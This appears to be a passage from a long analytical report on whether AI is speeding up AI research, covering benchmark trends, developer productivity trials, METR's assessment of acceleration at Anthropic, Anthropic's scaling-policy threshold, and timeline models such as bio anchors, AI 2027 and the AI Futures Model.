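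To test whether an apparent speed-up was just noise, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions for these three. This is consistent with a one-off change to a faster steady rate and shows no sign of the continually steepening curve that an intelligence explosion would produce.

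These measures share a weakness. Companies train reasoning models mostly on problems with checkable answers, and benchmarks consist mostly of such problems too. If progress sped up only on that kind of work, all three measures would still show an acceleration. Their agreement is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but much weaker evidence that AI began improving twice as fast at everything.

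### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and announced Mythos Preview about two months later. Todd asked whether this was the start of another acceleration. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend in Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), while Anthropic's internal version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. He guessed that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks and that Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end, in which case both could be right. A reader replied that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures, so the two were hardly independent.

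Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a lucky result or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. Anthropic could not keep increasing the size of its models at that rate.

Before he knew the result, Todd also predicted that Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon would be around 6 hours if the model was really six months ahead. The figure METR published in May was about half that, or one doubling less. Doublings take three to four months, so this amounts to roughly two and a half months of progress in two months, which is close to the existing trend. The result is evidence against a further speed-up, but it comes from only one model.

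Since then the public evidence has become harder to interpret. According to Globaia, METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled relies on Anthropic's version of the index and includes unreleased models. Latent Space reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the FrontierMath problems, which leaves little room to measure how much better the next model is. In the ECI's formula, going from 97.6% to 98.6% takes a larger gain in capability than going from 50% to 60%, and a few faulty questions can hide that gain.

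Benchmarks often contain faulty questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found errors in all six physics benchmarks they audited, including wrong reference solutions that caused correct answers to be marked as mistakes. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the problems in every set when given four tries at each. The published scores had understated how good models were at physics and how close they were to exhausting the benchmarks.

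However, allowing four tries can make a model look more reliable than it is. A model with a 44% chance of solving each problem on each independent try would solve 90% of problems at least once in four tries. The paper acknowledges that the average score per try is a better guide to reliability.

### Models at real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. In an early attempt in February 2026, an employee picked three tasks from his job that he expected to be hard for AI, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get models to do it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported testing those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

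A top ECI score therefore does not guarantee that a model can do the work of the people who compile the index. Epoch AI is an unusual employer, and a model that falls short of its standard might satisfy many others. But its staff analyse data, write code and draw conclusions entirely on computers, so if AI could already replace most researchers, Epoch AI should be one of the first places to see it.

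Whether newer models soon meet the standard depends partly on training. A company can easily generate millions of mathematics problems with answers for training, but not millions of research reports with reliable judgements of which findings matter.

### What the tests leave out

Some tests consist of problems that people find easy and models get wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) set 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a picture. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which did very well on reasoning and coding tests, scored 3.5%. Newer models may already do better, and an AI researcher may not need to be able to count loops. But results like these make it difficult to treat "human-level" as a single threshold.

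METR's tasks make models look better than they are overall, whereas a test that concentrates on one weakness makes them look worse. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can mark. Someone in an ordinary job often has to work out what the task is, get information from colleagues and deal with goals that change halfway through. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although performance on these was improving at a similar rate. So the gap could be a fixed delay of a few doublings, in which case the trend would still be a good guide to real work. But their messier tasks were still scored automatically, so the finding may not extend to work that only a person can judge. METR has since found that performance drops substantially when someone assesses the whole result instead of running an automatic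 test.

These measures also largely omit learning from experience, since a model usually starts each attempt afresh. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark for it in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. A person would normally improve after a few games, but Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models did. A model could have a very long time horizon on METR's tasks without being any better at learning from experience.

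## Measurements inside AI companies

The feedback argument depends on whether today's models help researchers build better ones sooner, which benchmarks of finished models don't measure. Researchers have studied this by running controlled trials, counting code, asking staff and, in one case, examining a company's internal records. The results range from a 19% slowdown among programmers in early 2025 to reports from Anthropic staff that AI makes them twelve times as productive. The best available estimate, from METR, is that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025.

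Much of this spread arises because people measure different things. AI may halve the time a programmer spends on one task but make much less difference to how quickly the company develops its next model.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The most rigorous evidence, which is also the oldest, comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 programmers who had each worked for about five years on a large open-source project. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. They had defined the tasks before the toss, so the results could not favor AI just because programmers chose easier work when they could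 use it.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, this means they needed about 71 minutes with it but believed they had taken 48. Becker and colleagues also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. Their predictions were even less accurate, at 39% and 38% of time saved, respectively.

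Screen recordings give some idea of what went wrong. Programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and Becker and colleagues think a newcomer to a small project might well have been faster with it.

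The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are very weak models by the standards of 2026, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to the present. The gap between the programmers' estimates of their speed and their actual speed matters more, because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating their own speed.

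### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR ran another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In February METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for those ten and by 4% for the newcomers. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

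METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the rules.

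For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, though the saving across all ten is 22%.

AI agents, which work on their own for long stretches, also made time harder to measure. Participants often did something unrelated while an agent worked, and some ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how many hours to count toward each task. A trial inside a leading AI company would face the same difficulties, and they would probably be worse because its staff rely on AI even more heavily.

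### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. This does not necessarily mean that they worked eight times as fast. With AI, programmers in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more lines of code for every hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish.

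In July, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to calculate what the eightfold increase would mean for research. His first step goes from code to the researcher. Let M be the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps with nothing except code, a standard economic formula gives the uplift, meaning how many times more productive AI makes the researcher, as:

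uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. It is much smaller than 8 because the researcher still has to choose experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues at the old speed.

The second step goes from the researcher to the company. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and coding agents do not supply any more of it. Kwa uses a rough formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

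research speed-up = uplift^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant to isolate AI's contribution, eight times as much code would make research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of about 3.5, rather than 2.83.

The first step assumes that code can partly stand in for other research work. Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on how well it can do so:

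| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If more code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute for everything else, they will spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour will produce the same output. These two effects nearly cancel out.

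A bigger problem is that eight times as much code may not be worth eight times as much. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In the 2025 trial, the completed work contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as a tool Kwa's colleagues made for diagramming how the tasks in a project depend on each other. Allowing for some of this, and for AI being less help with the most important code, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5.

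Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. With that figure, the same formulas give an uplift of 1.6 and research that is only 1.3 times as fast. A reader of Kwa's post described a similar experience in product development, where a team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

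The exponent of 0.55 is uncertain too. If labour accounted for only a third of research output, as in the case Ho and Whitfill considered, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.4 times as fast. Researchers can infer from code counts that AI probably helps a fair amount, but not whether it speeds up research modestly or doubles its pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at a company so far. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on it full time from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code statistics, spending on AI agents and the results of internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

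The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Drawing partly on evidence it could not publish, METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. There was some disagreement within the team, but most of those who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate.

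METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because easy ideas run out and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. It is confident that the speed-up did not come from training compute growing faster than before. Something else must have increased a great deal, and the obvious candidate is AI's own labour.

The size of the effect is less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval assumes the method is correct. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).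 When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Perhaps the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or perhaps Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Staff gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

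METR had been just as sceptical of a staff survey that Anthropic used to argue for the opposite conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

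If the twelvefold figure were right, Greenblatt's formula would imply that research is almost four times as fast, which is above METR's whole range. For a twelvefold uplift to only double the speed of research, labour would have to account for about 28% of research output, and computing power for nearly all the rest. So anyone who accepts the polls should also give more weight to the computing-power objection to an intelligence explosion.

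### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa calculated almost the same figure from the code data. The match is partly luck, since his estimate was for the spring and both have wide margins of error, but it shows that a doubling is compatible with what is known about how Anthropic's staff work.

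The timing fits less well. Kwa also gives the amount of code per contributor in earlier quarters, and his formulas turn it into these estimates:

| Quarter | Code, relative to 2021–2024 | Uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The index started rising faster in October 2025, when AI could have made research only about 1.3 times as fast. Faster research also takes some months to produce a better model. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI has accounted for most of the speed-up only since then.

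One possible cause is that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, having benefited later from large-scale training for reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training. Nobody credited that speedup to AI agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and the best models in the industry are not improving four times as fast as they were before 2024.

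This is a serious alternative, and METR itself mentions that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The finding about training compute does not rule it out, because a company can get more from a new kind of training without its total computing power growing any faster. But METR, unlike nostalgebraist, had seen the company's internal records on algorithms and training, and it still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

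One big model might also account for part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump could have come from the model's size, and would then be weak evidence of AI doing research, but the substantial acceleration after it would still need explaining.

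If a late switch to reasoning training is the cause, the pace of progress should double once and then stay steady. If AI is the cause, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve, and other companies with equally good agents should see a second acceleration of their own. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which favours AI as the cause, but a few months of data from one company are not enough to decide between the explanations.

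### Limits of the evidence

Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks with answers that a computer can check, and METR warns that the index may therefore exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. Later in November, METR tested models on work that depends more on judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so a company whose models improve twice as fast on checkable tasks may not be moving twice as fast towards automating its researchers.

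In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a related argument using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's benchmark trend would suggest. Four months is a short period, and he had no comparable data from Anthropic. But because these are real research tasks, they are more relevant to the feedback argument than test questions are.

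METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Staff said AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though some described "signs of life" in fully autonomous work. The acceleration measured so far therefore comes from people working with AI, and is only indirect evidence of what would happen if AI did the research alone.

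METR looked for limits in algorithms, data and computing power, including computing power for experiments, that might stop the acceleration. It saw no sign of a limit that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Economists would need these figures, among others, to estimate whether research gains exceed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

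There are reasonable grounds for trusting that judgement. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it had free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also reported that Anthropic had called off a planned check of how the company divides computing power between safety and capabilities, which a reviewer under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to disclose. But METR depends on companies for access and recognises that it could lose some by criticising them. The general finding of an acceleration seems fairly solid because the published index shows it too, but readers have to take the 80% figure almost entirely on trust.

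### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

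Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is steep, but it cannot be converted directly into a speed of progress because the index does not record how much time Claude saves at each level. If Claude instantly did 26% of the work people used to do and did not speed up the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If it also doubled the speed of the roughly 65% of work that it shares with people, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. The index also covers the company's current work, some of which people would never have done without AI.

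Anthropic compiled the index by having its own models rate internal documents and Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work is risky and that there is no standard method. A constant bias would affect the index's trend less than its level. But automation could appear to rise faster than it did if newer models rate AI's contribution more generously, or if AI writes more of the documents that the index relies on.

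### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In April the company wrote that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace".

By August, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

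METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

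Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence of the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. This concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making the argument, because it has trade secrets to protect and is about to list on the stock market.

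In the same statement, McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to report within weeks on its status under the policy. That status depends partly on whether the doubling has to come from AI alone, as the April wording implied. If it does, a twofold acceleration that is 80% due to AI falls slightly short. However, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thought the company had already crossed the threshold, according to the newsletter thezvi. METR's published data have a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to settle the question.

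Kwa has a different worry, that a company could already be moving very fast by the time a threshold of this kind applied. The threshold doesn't count growth in computing power, which AI companies are adding very quickly. He calculates that if Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold in two years while the uplift from AI reached 3.5, research would run about five times as fast by the time the AI-attributable part had doubled. The models themselves would improve by less than that, because some of the extra effort would only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

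## Quantitative models of when the threshold arrives

To turn trends into a date, modelers choose a threshold, estimate how much computing power or research it takes to get there, and project how fast those inputs will grow. They then adjust the projection to account for AI speeding up research. Most run the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, which gives a probability for each year instead of a single date.

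In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Eleven months earlier, one of its leaders had expected that AI would not automate even coding until 2032.

The simplest model of this kind uses revenue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The arithmetic is right, but every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI. More elaborate models also extrapolate a trend that may not last to a threshold that somebody had to guess.

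### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the most influential early model in 2020. Nobody knew how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, so she based her estimates on the human brain.

The blogger Scott Alexander goes through one version of the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Suppose an AI needs about 10¹⁶ operations a second to match a brain, and each of its parameters accounts for about 10 of them. It then needs 10¹⁵ parameters, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Patterns from earlier machine learning projects give the computing power needed for training:

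training compute = H × 10³⁰ operations

H is the time it takes to find out whether an action worked. It is one second for someone playing a slot machine, but it could be ten years, or about 300 million seconds, for someone starting a company. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and reaching the threshold could take 7 more tenfold increases in training compute or more than 15, depending on H, which nobody knew how to estimate. Cotra combined several calculations of this kind, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

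Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found its premises impressively correct but its conclusion about twenty years too late, and he attributed the error mainly to its estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Only one study of that rate existed when Cotra was writing, and she assumed somewhat slower progress than that study had found.

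The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the threshold requires ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, and training compute grows fourfold a year. If algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year, the threshold arrives in about 14 years. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, it arrives in about nine.

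Transformative AI has not arrived, though, so it is too early to say that a forecast of 2050 was twenty years too late. Alexander was comparing an old forecast with newer ones, including a scenario he had helped to write. The comparison is good evidence that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, but it can't show that her threshold was right.

Some readers suspect that Ajeya Cotra would have adjusted other parameters if her 2020 model had given an absurd-sounding date. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040 and said the change came mostly from thinking and talking about the subject rather than from events. Scott Alexander doubts that social pressure explains much, since there was only one study to choose from. But her revision shows that the model could give quite different dates when its parameters were adjusted.

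Later models kept the brain-based threshold and added feedback from automation. Tom Davidson's model gave 2040 when he built it. With newer figures for computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, while a similar model by Epoch AI gives 2034. According to the December paper, brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, because the roboticist Hans Moravec and others picked dates decades ago that still look reasonable. That is generous to Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010, the only one of these dates that has passed, and in 1999 changed his prediction to 2040.

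### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story told in dated steps about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander. In the part that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. During 2027 AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* says this last stretch could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower.

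For most of the authors, 2027 or 2028 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than Automated Coder, was 2030. The medians were later because AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it, which gives the forecast a long tail of later dates. Many people still read the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027.

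Writing a story one step at a time can also produce a date that is too early. Suppose the path to superhuman AI has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A story that always follows the most likely next step reaches superhuman AI after two and a half years. But there is only an 8% chance that all five steps take 6 months, and the most likely total is four and a half years. The details of a story are unlikely for a similar reason. In episode *50* of AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the scenario end up with.

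A separate numerical model stood behind the scenario. In 2025 titotal, who also found the mistake in the LEAP survey, published a long critique of it. A central complaint was about how the model extended METR's time horizons. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many of them then fit into:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

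With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. This is how long it would take AI to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year's work:

| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 103 months | 41 months |

In the last column, an AI that starts 900 times worse reaches the threshold only about seven months later. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times get shorter, which titotal argued had little support from data or theory.

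The group argues in its defence that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the curve must go to infinity at some point. That seems right if AI does become that capable, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend, and the date depends on that. Lifland first replied that the critique was not strong enough to move the group's median much, but later added that the resulting changes might move it significantly.

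### The AI Futures Model

The group's new model, published in December 2025, divides the future into three stages:

- AI progresses to an Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- It then progresses to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.
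- After that, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of ways to improve.

For the first stage, the modellers extended METR's trend to the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need. They let the trend slow if computing power or staff grew more slowly, and speed up as AI took over more of the research. The second stage depends mainly on "research taste", their term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The third stage is fast if AI's research taste improves more quickly than new ideas get harder to find, which is another form of the condition r > 1.

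The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. Most of the shift came from changing how the model represents AI's help with research before coding is fully automated, and less came from new evidence about AI. The paper acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for Automated Coder (AC) was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, and gave a range from mid-2027 (10th percentile) to 2085 (90th). Kokotajlo found it hard to believe that AC was more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he mostly deferred to the model.

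### Earlier dates in April and August

Both men moved their dates earlier twice in the next eight months. These are their medians for Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came partly from new measurements, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Time horizons had kept growing quickly, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At 4 months per doubling, this lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, which is a good part of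 his revision.

In August the group added two ways of locating the Automated Coder milestone, because nobody knew what time horizon it corresponds to, or whether any finite one would do. One uses revenue. The other uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version in which the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

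months to AC = d × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Here d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The base-2 logarithm of 19 is 4.25, so AC arrives after 4.25 doublings of 5 months each, or about 21 months, in May 2028.

The present uplift is the weakest of these inputs. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of METR's result from its second trial with programmers, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and 4 gives September 2027. The uplift required at AC matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months.

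Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for AC, but the same person had chosen the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

The ranges were still very wide. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Some of the earlier ones allowed for government intervention, so the August dates in the table are not strictly comparable with the others.

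### How AI 2027 compares with events

The group also uses *AI 2027* to forecast, by comparing the pace of events with the scenario's. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

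The percentage depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. When they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping similar ones, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator. With newer data, they raised the main figure to about 75% in July. By August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the method.

An average also doesn't show which predictions failed. In the February grading, AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of the predicted pace, and faster progress on measures such as benchmark scores and data centres raised the average. The scenario depends much more on that speed-up than on any benchmark. The figure was low partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping research when the scenario began. Revenue later exceeded the scenario's prediction, but the Chinese government did not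 carry out the predicted mid-2026 merger of the country's AI projects.

The OpenAI figures on real research tasks that Naam cited against METR's trend also fall far below the scenario's curve for task length. So in autumn 2026, events could be behind or ahead of the scenario, depending on the measure.

### The November update

METR found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), when they reproduced the trends of *AI 2027* with their model, progress did not reach that speed until about April 2027. They therefore concluded that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

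The size of that lead depends on how an overall speed-up is converted into an algorithmic one. *AI 2027* applies its multipliers only to algorithms, which it treats as about half of AI progress. An overall speed-up of 1.7 then means that algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast, which happens in the story around January 2027. By this cruder calculation, reality is only about two months ahead. The group's calculation may well be better, because improved algorithms help only after a company has trained a new model with them.

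The update then estimates the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's index of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
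| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can cause an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

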